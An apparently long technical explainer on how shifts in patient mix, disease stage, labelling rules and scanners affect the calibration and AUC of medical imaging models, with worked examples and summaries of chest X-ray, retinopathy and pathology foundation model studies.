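### A different mix of patients

Under population shift, patients who look alike have the same risk as before, but some kinds of patient become more common. This should change a perfect model's AUC but not its calibration, the reverse of what prevalence shift does. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) simulates both kinds of shift in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital.

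In the diagnostic simulation, the disease affects one measurement, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 in healthy patients and on 1 in diseased ones. The disease rate is 20% in screening and 50% in the hospital. The AUC is 0.76 in both places, but half the hospital patients who score 0.20 on a model from the screening programme have the disease. In the prognostic simulation, a patient's characteristics determine the risk of a future event. The average risk is one third in both the general practice and the hospital, but individual risks vary less in the hospital. A perfect model stays calibrated in both places, but its AUC is about 0.65 in the practice and 0.61 in the hospital, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank.

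Van Amsterdam also examined 1,170 external tests of 342 published models for cardiovascular disease. The AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts, but this is weak support because only 16 of the tests concerned diagnostic models. The theory also implies that if a model's AUC and calibration both stay the same at a new hospital, the most likely reason is that its patients resemble the old ones. The result is then little evidence of how well the model would work on different patients. There are exceptions, and a footnote in the paper describes a case where the patients differ but the AUC happens to stay the same.

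A score that is right only on average lacks this protection, as the example of inpatients and outpatients with the same score of 0.30 showed. In the prognostic simulation, one number determines both the score and the risk, so a calibrated score equals every patient's risk. But an image classifier compresses thousands of pixels into one score.

Suppose two types of patient both get a score of 0.6. The true risk is 0.4 for the first type and 0.8 for the second. Hospital A has equal numbers of each among the images with this score, so 60% of them show disease and the score is calibrated. At hospital B, 90% are of the first type and 10% of the second:

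$0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.8=0.44$

The score is now 16 percentage points too high, although no patient's risk has changed. The error is the change in the mix (40 points) multiplied by the difference in risk (0.4). It can therefore be large only if the mix changes a lot and the model fails to separate patients whose risks differ a lot.

Hospital B could use local labels to lower the score from 0.60 to 0.44, which would restore calibration on average. The score would then be 0.04 too high for each patient of the first type, down from 0.20, but 0.36 too low for each patient of the second type, up from 0.20. The second group is smaller, and its members have the higher risk.

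### Calibration within subgroups

If the model were calibrated separately for each type of patient, the mix would not matter. When a share $s$ of the images with score $s$ shows disease in every group $g$, the same holds for the whole cohort:

$P(Y=1\mid s)=\sum_g P(g\mid s)\times s=s$

The shares $P(g\mid s)$ always add up to one, so their sizes make no difference. In the example, the model would have to score the first type 0.4 and the second 0.8, which it can do only if the image, or an extra input such as the patient's age, reveals the type. Developers can then fit a separate correction for each group on labelled source images, and the corrected scores remain calibrated at any hospital that has the same groups in different proportions.

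This protects only the groups that someone has checked. Suppose the two types are equally common among men and women at hospital A. The score of 0.6 is then correct for both sexes, and checking by sex reveals no error. If 90% of each sex at hospital B are of the first type, the score is 16 percentage points too high for both. Within a checked group, a given score must also correspond to the same risk at both hospitals, and changes in disease stage or scanner can prevent this.

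Checking calibration in many patient groups takes many labelled images. One calibration curve for pneumothorax took more than 3,300 labelled X-rays. Ten groups of that size would need more than 33,000, and a group that makes up 2% of patients would reach that size only in a collection of more than 165,000. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, warn that performance and calibration may degrade more in underrepresented subgroups. These subgroups also have the least data for checking calibration, and small samples inflate the ECE, so a high ECE in a small group is hard to interpret.

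An alternative is to train the model so that its features look the same for every hospital or population. Abdelsamea and colleagues caution that doing this too strongly may suppress differences between demographic groups that matter for diagnosis. In the example with two types of patient, this could remove the information the model needs to give one type 0.4 and the other 0.8.

### Disease stage and severity

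A hospital that finds a disease earlier than another usually sees smaller or fainter signs of it. This difference is called manifestation shift, and adjusting for the disease rate doesn't correct it, even when the rate is known exactly. Suppose 10% of patients at each of two hospitals have a disease, and a model flags 95% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones. The model's sensitivity is 86% at hospital A, where 80% of cases are advanced, but only 59% at hospital B, where 20% are.

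The model flags 14.9% of images at hospital B, compared with 17.6% at A. Black-box estimation attributes the difference to a lower disease rate at B, which it estimates at 6.4%, although the true rate is still 10%. The table shows what happens if B applies the prior-odds correction with this estimate. For simplicity, the example assumes that the model gives one score to all flagged images and another to all the rest, and that both scores are calibrated at A.

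| Images | Score from hospital A | Share with disease at B | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Not flagged | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.011 |

The correction makes the score more accurate for flagged images but less accurate for unflagged ones, where early cases have accumulated. Nearly 5% of the unflagged patients have the disease, but their corrected score is about 1%. If B knew that its disease rate was 10%, the formula would leave the scores unchanged, and the score for unflagged patients would still be far too low.

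Van Amsterdam's definition of a shift in case-mix excludes situations where the hospital affects how a disease presents as well as how common it is. In those situations, neither AUC nor calibration is guaranteed to stay stable. Presentation and prevalence often change together, for instance when a specialist centre receives patients whom other doctors have already examined and judged seriously ill.

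The mammography study by De Vries and colleagues gives some idea of how much sensitivity can vary between kinds of case. Sensitivity was 91% for cancers found at screening but only 34% for those that appeared between rounds. An evaluation with equal numbers of the two would put sensitivity at about 63%. The groups don't correspond neatly to stages. Some cancers in the second group may have been too small to see at screening or may not have existed yet, while those in the first group were by definition visible to human readers. The comparison also doesn't measure calibration.

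### From children to adults

Age affects the anatomy in an image and the illnesses that accompany a disease. Models can also use age as a shortcut. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, models have relied on signs of age or sex in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease, which reduces their performance in underrepresented groups such as children.

In *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection*, Neo (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of children's chest X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, and also tested it on 1,000 X-rays from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a collection of mostly adult patients. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the average AUC for pneumonia was 0.974 on held-out PneumoniaMNIST images and 0.746 on the RSNA images. The AUC of a much smaller network fell by a similar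 amount, from 0.882 to 0.665. Neo selected the RSNA images so that half showed pneumonia, but AUC doesn't depend on the disease rate, so this choice cannot explain the drop.

Several other differences can explain the result. The adult X-rays came from different scanners and protocols. PneumoniaMNIST also stores each image at 28 × 28 pixels, and the network received these images enlarged to 224 × 224. The adult images had far more detail before Neo resized them.

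In a second test, the ResNet-18 reached an AUC of 0.955 on the full-resolution collection from which PneumoniaMNIST was made. Those X-rays show children from the same hospital, so a change in resolution alone seems to lower performance only slightly. The two sets could share some X-rays, though, so the test may be too easy. Even if resolution accounts for only a small part of the fall to 0.746, the effects of age and scanner still cannot be separated.

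Retraining the last layer of the ResNet-18 on 400 adult X-rays raised the AUC only to 0.763. Neo measured calibration only on the children's images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's confidence fell along with its AUC.

The labels also differed. The children's images were labelled "pneumonia" or "normal", whereas radiologists labelled the adult images by marking opacities, the cloudy areas that pneumonia can cause. Some of the apparent errors on adults may therefore come from a different definition of a positive image.

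## Differences in how images are labelled

A difference in labelling rules, like the one between the two collections in Neo's pneumonia test, is an annotation shift. It changes the labels used to check the model's scores, but not the images or the scores themselves.

### Where labels come from

| Source of the label | What it records | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | What a pathologist sees in a tissue sample | The needle can miss the tumour, pathologists disagree about borderline tissue, and most patients never have a biopsy |
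| Follow-up | Whether the disease appears later | Some patients move away, and a cancer found two years later may not have existed at the time of the scan |
| Expert panel | The majority opinion of several readers | The readers may share the same habits, and often don't know the patient's history |
| Single reader | One doctor's opinion | The reader can overlook something or have an unusual threshold for borderline cases |
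| Software that mines reports | What a radiologist wrote | The software misreads some sentences, and radiologists don't write down everything they see |

Labels based on radiology reports can differ from labels based on the images themselves in many cases. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of label for 500 chest X-ray studies from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled the images by majority vote, without the reports or the patients' histories. Another radiologist labelled the summary section of each report without seeing the images. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how one counts uncertain reports.

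The panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 studies, but the label from the report was negative for 101 of them, partly because radiologists in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. For fluid around the lung, 65 studies had a positive report and a negative panel label. The radiologists who wrote those reports could look at earlier X-rays, so they sometimes recorded a trace of remaining fluid that the panel didn't count. A panel's labels are therefore not always more accurate than those from a report.

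*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes a similar comparison of reports with image readings for 1,000 studies, most of which had a finding in the report. The report was normal but the image reader saw an abnormality in 239 studies, and the report had a finding but the reader saw no abnormality in 194.

### How software handles uncertain reports

Labelling hundreds of thousands of X-rays by hand would be very expensive, so CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use labels that software extracts from radiology reports. The program that Irvin and colleagues wrote for CheXpert first finds every phrase in the report's summary that refers to one of 14 observations. It then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. An observation is labelled positive if any mention of it is positive, uncertain if at least one mention is uncertain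 and none is positive, and negative if every mention is negative. If the report doesn't mention the observation, the label is left blank.

Programs that use rules to label radiology reports can misread them. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses doubt, but a program that looked for negations first would record that there is no pneumothorax. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a Boston report that found "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which labelling software marked as positive for pneumonia. Programs also differ in how well they recognise negative findings. On 1,000 hand-labelled reports, Irvin and colleagues' program had an F1 score of 0.83 for recognising that a report ruled out atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), compared with 0.53 for the program behind the NIH labels.

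Even when the software reads a report correctly, developers must decide what to do with "uncertain" and blank labels. They usually count blanks as negative. For uncertain labels, a policy called U-Ones counts them as positive, U-Zeros counts them as negative, and U-Ignore leaves them out of training. An X-ray whose report reads "may represent pneumonia" is therefore a positive example under U-Ones and a negative one under U-Zeros. The table shows the effect on the CheXpert training set:

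| Finding | Positive reports (the disease rate under U-Zeros) | Uncertain reports | Disease rate under U-Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 9.2% | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| Atelectasis | 15.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.8% |

For pneumonia, a model calibrated under U-Ones would give scores that are on average more than four times too high under U-Zeros.

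Neither policy is better for every finding. Irvin and colleagues trained a network under each and tested it on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. U-Ones gave the higher AUC for atelectasis (0.858 against 0.811) and U-Zeros for consolidation (0.932 against 0.899). The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence by itself. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) supports the atelectasis result. It compared the software's labels directly with a panel's reading of the images and found an F1 for atelectasis of 0.51 under U-Ones and 0.30 under U-Zeros, so many of the X-rays with a hedged report evidently did show atelectasis.

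Radiologists also hedge to different degrees. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, notes that more cautious radiologists may lean towards "uncertain" even when a finding is likely. If hospital B's radiologists hedge more than hospital A's, B will have more positive labels under U-Ones or fewer under U-Zeros, even if the patients are identical. The software can't correct for this because, according to *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025), rule-based programs recognise only explicit hedges such as "possibly" and don't estimate how likely the finding is.

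Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, applied both the U-Ones and U-Zeros policies to the same 1,349 chest X-ray examinations. Under U-Ones, 144 were positive for atelectasis and 45 for edema, compared with 88 and 20 under U-Zeros. They argue that the policies define two different targets rather than two estimates of one truth. They appear to have trained separate models for each policy, so their ECE figures don't isolate the effect of relabelling.

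A single calibration study can use several labelling rules. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on Stanford labels under U-Ones and checked them on Stanford images that a panel had read. Their Boston test used labels from software and excluded the 19 X-rays with an uncertain pneumothorax label. This exclusion could make the DenseNet look more overconfident than it was, because the model had learned to treat such cases as positive. But the exclusion can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 19 X-rays had scored 0.9 or more and counted as positive, the share of positive images at those scores would have risen from 69% to 82%, still below 90%.

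### One score under two grading rules

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). Suppose hospital A calls an image positive from grade 2 and hospital B from grade 3. A model trained at A gives three different scores to 300 images:

| Score | Grade 0–1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3–4 | Positive by A's rule | Positive by B's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
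| 0.9 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

The model is perfectly calibrated under A's rule. Under B's rule, only 45% of the images with a score of 0.9 are positive, and the ECE on the score is 0.33. The AUC is 0.86 under both rules, so it does not reveal the miscalibration. The 45% depends on the mix of grades. If only 18 of the 90 images that are positive under A's rule had been grade 3 or 4, rather than 45 of them, the share under B's rule would have been 18%.

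The correction for a new disease rate doesn't solve this problem. The share of positive images falls from 50% at A to 17% at B, so the formula lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.64, which is still much too high. The formula fails because B's negative images, unlike A's, include grade 2 eyes with visible damage. The result would be worse if B estimated its rate from unlabelled images. Because the scores are the same as before, both EM and black-box estimation would estimate the rate at 50% and leave the 0.9 unchanged.

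### Evidence from chest X-ray collections

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, challenged an assumption made in much of the work on generalisation at the time, that hospitals' images and disease rates differed but a given image would get the same label everywhere. They trained DenseNets on four large public collections with more than 200,000 X-rays in total, and tested each network on the other collections. Performance transferred best for enlarged hearts, edema and fluid around the lung, and worst for "infiltration", a vague term for a cloudy area. Results for pneumonia varied widely.

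More than half of the findings transferred well while the rest gave variable results, and Cohen and colleagues argued that this would not have happened if only the images had changed. They also compared the NIH labels with other groups' new labels for the same images. For pneumonia, the F1 between old and new labels was as low as 0.10. Two groups that both relabelled NIH images for opacity agreed better, with an F1 of 0.73.

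The relabelling shows that the labels differ, since the images were identical. Uneven transfer is weaker evidence, because a new scanner could also blur the signs of one disease and leave another clearly visible. The paper's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its claim that the problem lies in the labels and not in the images. The paper also attributes the disagreement mainly to radiologists rather than software, partly because two programs gave nearly the same labels on MIMIC-CXR. But Johnson and colleagues used the same list of search phrases for both programs, which explains some of that agreement.

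Cohen and colleagues reset each model's threshold on every test set to rule out miscalibration as an explanation, so the study doesn't measure how calibration changed. They suggested naming a prediction after its training data, for example "NIH Pneumonia". They also advised against fine-tuning models on a hospital's own data, because they thought the models would probably learn local biases that don't match what the images show.

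### Calibrated to local labels or to disease

That advice depends on what a score should mean. A score can be calibrated to the local labels $L$ or to the disease itself, $D$:

$P(L=1\mid s)=s\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(D=1\mid s)=s$

Suppose a share $q$ of the images with a given score show disease, and label errors don't depend on the image once the disease status is known. If the labelling procedure has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the share with a positive label is

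$P(L=1\mid s)=\text{Se}\,q+(1-\text{Sp})(1-q)$

If a model's scores are correctly calibrated to the disease, 90% of the images it scores at 0.9 show the disease. Hospital B's labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so 72.5% of these images have a positive label (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Measured against those labels, the model appears overconfident by 17.5 percentage points, although the error is entirely in the labels. Lowering the score to 0.725 would improve the measured calibration but make the score less accurate about the disease.

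Label errors can also hide miscalibration. If hospital A's labels have the same error rates as hospital B's, a model trained on them will learn to give these images a probability of 0.725. The model will look perfectly calibrated because 72.5% of the images at both hospitals have a positive label, even though 90% of the patients have the disease. Something similar could affect a model trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. If radiologists in both places leave enlarged hearts out of many intensive care reports, and developers count blanks as negative, the model can pass a calibration test on MIMIC-CXR and still underestimate how many hearts are enlarged.

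A hospital can collect hundreds of local labels from its own reports, while biopsies and years of follow-up exist only for some patients. Local labels also reflect the decision that doctors have to make. If hospital B refers patients to a specialist from grade 3, its doctors need the probability of grade 3 or above, and even an accurate probability of grade 2 or above can't replace it.

One reason to calibrate a model's scores to disease rather than to labels is that disease is what harms patients. A score calibrated to disease would also mean the same thing at every hospital, and the model would not be rewarded for copying labelling mistakes such as a misread negation.

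Which standard is better depends on why the labels differ. The objection to tuning on local data is convincing when B's labels contain more errors than A's, but much less so when B has deliberately chosen another threshold. Grade 2 is real damage, but the local rule, not the word "disease", determines whether such an eye counts as positive. A calibration result is easier to interpret if the researchers state which rule and which source of labels they used.

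### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal the difference

Unlike a new scanner or population, a pure annotation shift cannot be detected from unlabelled images. In the retinopathy example, both hospitals could have the same images. Every statistic computed from the images or the model's scores would then be identical, however many images B collected.

*Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with gene data rather than images. The researchers trained a classifier on a cohort with six tumour subtypes and tested it on cohorts whose labelling standard has only five, so any prediction of the sixth counted as wrong. Removing this subtype from the classifier's options, without retraining, raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7% in a cohort of 987 patients. Expectation-maximisation (EM), applied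 to the predictions without labels, failed to rule out the sixth subtype and estimated that 7.5% of patients had it. A second automatic method also failed, and the researchers concluded that the list of permitted labels has to come from a cohort's documentation.

### The Delft framework

If both hospitals have labelled images, other tests become possible. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, defines annotation shift as a change in

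$P(Y_{\text{label}}\mid Y_{\text{true}})$

where $Y_{\text{true}}$ is the patient's actual condition and $Y_{\text{label}}$ is the label that someone assigned. Castro and colleagues had defined it as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the label for a given image. The two definitions differ when, for example, a new scanner makes the same disease look different and radiologists adapt to it. The label for a given image then changes, but patients with the same condition still get the same label, so by the Delft definition there is no annotation shift.

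Nobody can observe $Y_{\text{true}}$ directly in most datasets, so the framework combines three indirect tests:

1. Train a classifier to tell which hospital an image came from. If it does no better than chance, a difference between scanners is a less likely explanation.
2. Compare the share of positive labels at the two hospitals.
3. Train one model at each hospital, test each at the other, and calculate the net direction of the errors, which is the share of predictions above the label minus the share below it.

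The third test is the most informative. Suppose hospital A labels grade 2 images as positive and hospital B labels them as negative. A model that has learned A's rule will call too many images positive at B, and a model that has learned B's rule will call too few positive at A. If 15% of images are grade 2 and both models read the grades perfectly, the net direction is +0.15 for A's model at B and −0.15 for B's model at A. In simulations, a different labelling threshold produced this reversal, whereas a different disease rate had much smaller effects.

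Ianatchkova also tested the framework on hip X-rays graded for osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. Hospital A's rule counted grade 2 and above as positive, and hospital B's counted grade 1 and above. Both "hospitals" had the same images, so the classifier in the first test was right only 51% of the time. The model trained under A's rule had a net direction of 0.12 on A's labels and −0.02 on B's. The model trained under B's rule had a net direction of 0.18 on A's labels. The changes are in the expected directions but modest for such a large difference in the rules.

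Real hospitals would be a harder test of the framework. The clearest evidence for annotation shift requires images whose source a classifier can't identify, but networks can identify the source of a chest X-ray almost perfectly. If a new scanner changes how the disease itself looks, the errors can resemble those from a new labelling rule. The third test detects only consistent differences in strictness, so it could miss a hospital whose readers are less reliable. B also needs enough labelled images to train its own model. Ianatchkova presents the framework as a way to compare explanations and says that stronger evidence requires outside information, such as expert consensus, independent measurements or later outcomes.

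### Reading the same images by both rules

A more direct test is to have readers label the same sample of images twice, once by each hospital's rule. Any difference between the two sets of labels then can't come from differences in patients or scanners. None of the studies above did this with readers from two hospitals and those hospitals' own rules.

Suppose B selects 100 of its images with a score of about 0.9. By A's rule 70 are positive, and by B's rule 45 are. The gap between the score and B's labels then has two parts:

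$0.90-0.45=(0.90-0.70)+(0.70-0.45)$

The first part, 20 percentage points, remains when the images are labelled by the rule the developers used to train the model, so it comes from other differences, such as scanners or patients, or from an error the model already had at A. The second part, 25 points, comes from the labelling rules. If all 25 disagreements go the same way, its 95% interval runs from about 17 to 33 points, so even 100 images can be enough to show that the rules matter. The sample should also include lower scores, because the size of the error can vary with the score, as it did in the retinopathy example.

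Readers should not see each other's labels or the model's scores. Some images need two readings by the same rule, because readers disagree even with identical instructions. When three raters relabelled NIH images for opacity, for instance, they disagreed on 10% of them. Readers from A may misjudge images from B's unfamiliar scanner, so it helps to include images from both hospitals. If the labels come from reports, B can run both hospitals' software and policies on the same reports. This takes no extra reading but doesn't reveal differences in how radiologists write.

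Double reading shows how much the two labelling rules differ. To learn which rule identifies the disease more accurately, the hospitals would also need biopsies or follow-up for at least some of the same patients.

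## How a shift moves images in the model's feature space

A new scanner, stain or patient group changes the images, unlike a new labelling rule, but the model's score for an image changes only if the feature vector does. Some small changes in the feature vector make the model miss a disease it would otherwise have detected, even though some large changes have no effect on the score.

### Images as points

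Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, the 1,024 numbers in a DenseNet-121 feature vector specify a point in a 1,024-dimensional space called feature space. The usual formulas for distance and angle still apply there, and images with similar features lie close together. Because the training loss falls when diseased and healthy images get different scores, training gathers each class into its own region, or cluster.

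The head computes a logit $z=w\cdot h+b$, where $w\cdot h$ is the weighted sum of the features. The logit is zero on a flat boundary that is perpendicular to $w$ and divides the feature space in two. An image's distance from that boundary is $|z|/|w|$, so confidence grows with distance. With more than two classes, each pair has a boundary where the two logits are equal. These boundaries depend only on the head's weights, which are fixed after training, so they don't move when the model is used on images from another hospital.

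Suppose a different scanner moves an image from $h$ to $h+d$. The new logit is

$z'=w\cdot(h+d)+b=z+w\cdot d$

Only the part of the displacement $d$ that runs along $w$ affects the score. Take a model with two features, where the first measures a line along the lung edge and the second measures haze. The weights are 2 and 0 and the constant is −3, so $z=2h_1-3$. The table shows what four kinds of movement do to the score of one diseased and one healthy image:

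| Movement | Score of the diseased image | Score of the healthy image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Along $w$: the first feature falls by 2 in both images | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Across $w$: the second feature rises by 4 in both images | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stretching: both images move to twice their distance from the boundary | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Merging: the diseased image moves next to the healthy one | 0.07 | 0.05 |

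When all images move the same distance along $w$, every logit changes by the same constant. Decisions and confidence change, but the AUC stays the same, and subtracting that constant restores the scores. This pattern roughly fits the mammography scanners that disrupted the balance between sensitivity and specificity while the AUC stayed near 0.89.

Movement perpendicular to $w$ does not change any score, although a second network could use the haze to identify the hospital. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to $w$. In 1,024 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction has on average only about 2.5% of its length along $w$. But scanner effects are not random, and haze could easily hide or imitate the line that the first feature measures.

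Stretching the features by a factor of two doubles every logit, which raises confidence without changing decisions. If the scores were calibrated before the shift, the calibration slope is now 0.5, and temperature scaling with $T=2$ restores calibration exactly.

Merging is the hardest to repair because once diseased and healthy images have nearly the same logits, no adjustment to the logits can separate them. If the two clusters still differ in some feature, a retrained head could use that feature to separate them, but if they overlap in every feature, the network has lost the information needed to tell them apart.

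### Neural collapse

Late in training, the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the points for different classes become equally far apart, and the head's weights line up with them. Papyan and colleagues found this pattern, known as neural collapse, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. The points for $C$ classes span only $C-1$ dimensions. With two classes they span a line, so in the extreme case the training features no longer vary along the other 1,023 dimensions of a DenseNet's feature space.

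This works well for classification but removes directions that could reveal an unfamiliar image. If all training images come from one scanner, it leaves the same traces in diseased and healthy images, so preserving those traces does not lower the loss. Standard techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, tend to remove them. An image from an unfamiliar source may then land inside one of the clusters and get a confident score.

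Yang and colleagues measured how far this goes with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the features spread:

$r=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Bigr)$

Here $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$. Variance spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 features, but after training on a set of colon tissue images, the effective rank of those features was only 5.2. In six of the eight collections the researchers tested, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two, photographs of rocks and of garbage, kept a much higher rank because images within a class looked very different.

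The features still varied slightly along the lost directions. In 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed collections, unfamiliar images varied more outside the class directions than familiar ones did. But the head gives these directions almost no weight, so the difference hardly affects the logits. Starting from a network with richer features doesn't prevent the problem, because its effective rank also fell as the researchers trained it further on a single collection.

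The argument applies to training images from the same source. If the images come from several hospitals with different disease rates, traces of the hospital in each image help predict the label, so training preserves them. Training without disease labels doesn't penalize a network for keeping these traces either.

### Hospital signatures in pathology

In 2018, Zech and colleagues used a network trained to recognise NIH X-rays, and it did so almost without error. Later studies examined whether networks built for other purposes also encode which hospital an image came from. Many examined pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images, usually without disease labels. Developers typically leave such a network unchanged and train a small classifier on its features.

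De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 patches of tissue. The patches showed five cancer types and came from five medical centres. For each patch, the researchers found the 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

$R=\dfrac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$

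An index below 1 means that patches with similar features share a centre more often than a cancer type. The index was 0.74 for Phikon-v2, 0.88 for UNI and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. The index probably understates the differences between models, because each patch has nine others from the same slide. These share both its cancer type and its centre, so any of them among its neighbours pull the index towards 1.

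De Jong and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the features. With features from Phikon-v2, a classifier identified the centre for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83.0%. With the shorter of Virchow2's two feature vectors, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. So even when a model's index is above 1, its features can still clearly identify the centre.

The centre also influenced errors. One classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the misleading neighbours behind its wrong predictions should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

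A larger benchmark, PathoROB, extends this work to 20 models, 34 centres and about 100,000 patches. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that developed the benchmark with the company Aignostics and others, reports that classifiers identified the hospital from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher. PathoROB calculates its index differently from the earlier study, so its scores are not comparable with that study's range of 0.74 to 1.2.

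### The same tissue on six scanners

Identifying the hospital shows that the features have moved, but the movement could be entirely across $w$. A stronger test is to scan the same tissue on several machines and compare the outputs. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) compared lung cancer slides from 323 specimens, scanned using six scanners. They trained classifiers on features from five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of treatment, and tested them on 224 of the specimens.

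One measure of how much a specimen's logits vary across scanners is their standard deviation divided by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the model. For example, a mean logit of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.4. Scores one standard deviation below and above that mean would be 0.77 and 0.94 for the same piece of tissue. Since patients and biology are identical across the scans, the variation must come from the scanning. However, the ratio becomes very large for specimens whose mean logit is close to zero, even if their scores hardly differ.

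An extra training loss called ScanGen reduced the disagreement. It pulls together the features of the same specimen on different scanners and pushes apart those of different specimens on the same scanner. The ratio fell by 8% to 69%, and the AUC rose slightly for all five models. The method needs specimens scanned on several machines, but 54 were enough for this part of the training. With only three types of scanner in training, agreement across all six still improved by 27%.

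Other results for foundation models are more encouraging. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve of them with ordinary convolutional networks under eleven realistic image changes and found the foundation models consistently more robust. Medium-sized models did at least as well as larger ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness to differences in stain and scanner in several models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. These findings are compatible with the presence of hospital signatures in the features, since a classifier can leave much of the information in its features unused.

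Developers can also reduce the signatures themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training of ten models raised their average PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which appears to be a revised version of the same work, found that the models' scores converged towards 0.9 whatever their starting point. In one of the three datasets, however, neighbouring patches shared a class slightly less often than before. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes its models as the most robust available, but this is the developers' own assessment, and Aignostics helped to create both Atlas 2 and PathoROB.

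### How a hospital's mark becomes a shortcut

A mark that identifies the hospital becomes useful to a classifier when disease rates differ between the training hospitals. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of images from two hospitals. At the first, half the patches contain tumour, and at the second only 2% do. Let $t$ be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the evidence of tumour in the tissue itself, and let $m$ be a feature that is 1 for the first hospital's stain and 0 for the second's. By Bayes' rule, the logit that minimises the training loss is

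$z=t+3.9m-3.9$

because the log odds of tumour are 0 at the first hospital and −3.9 at the second. The weight of 3.9 on the hospital's mark is the difference between the two. If both hospitals had the same disease rate, the weight would be zero.

A patch whose tissue is 20 times as common in tumours as in normal samples has $t=3.0$. The model gives it a score of 0.95 with the first hospital's stain and 0.29 with the second's. Each score is correct at its own hospital. But if a third hospital uses the second hospital's stain and half of its patches contain tumour, the correct score there is 0.95, while the model still outputs 0.29 and classifies the patch as normal.

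Training has tilted $w$ towards the direction that separates the hospitals. A difference in stain that would have moved images at right angles to $w$, without affecting the model's output, now moves them partly along $w$ and changes the output.

BIFOLD describes a case like this, in which a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* adds that this hospital had sent almost only healthy samples. One case is enough to show that the mechanism can occur, but not to estimate how often it does.

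A model that relies on a shortcut can pass ordinary tests, or even score higher on them. In the example with two training hospitals, using the stain raises the AUC on held-out patches from the same hospitals, because the stain separates the hospital with many tumours from the one with few. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, found a similar problem when they tested whether predictions from tissue features stayed stable as the mix of patients changed. Some predictions depended on the type of cancer, which the AUC had not shown.

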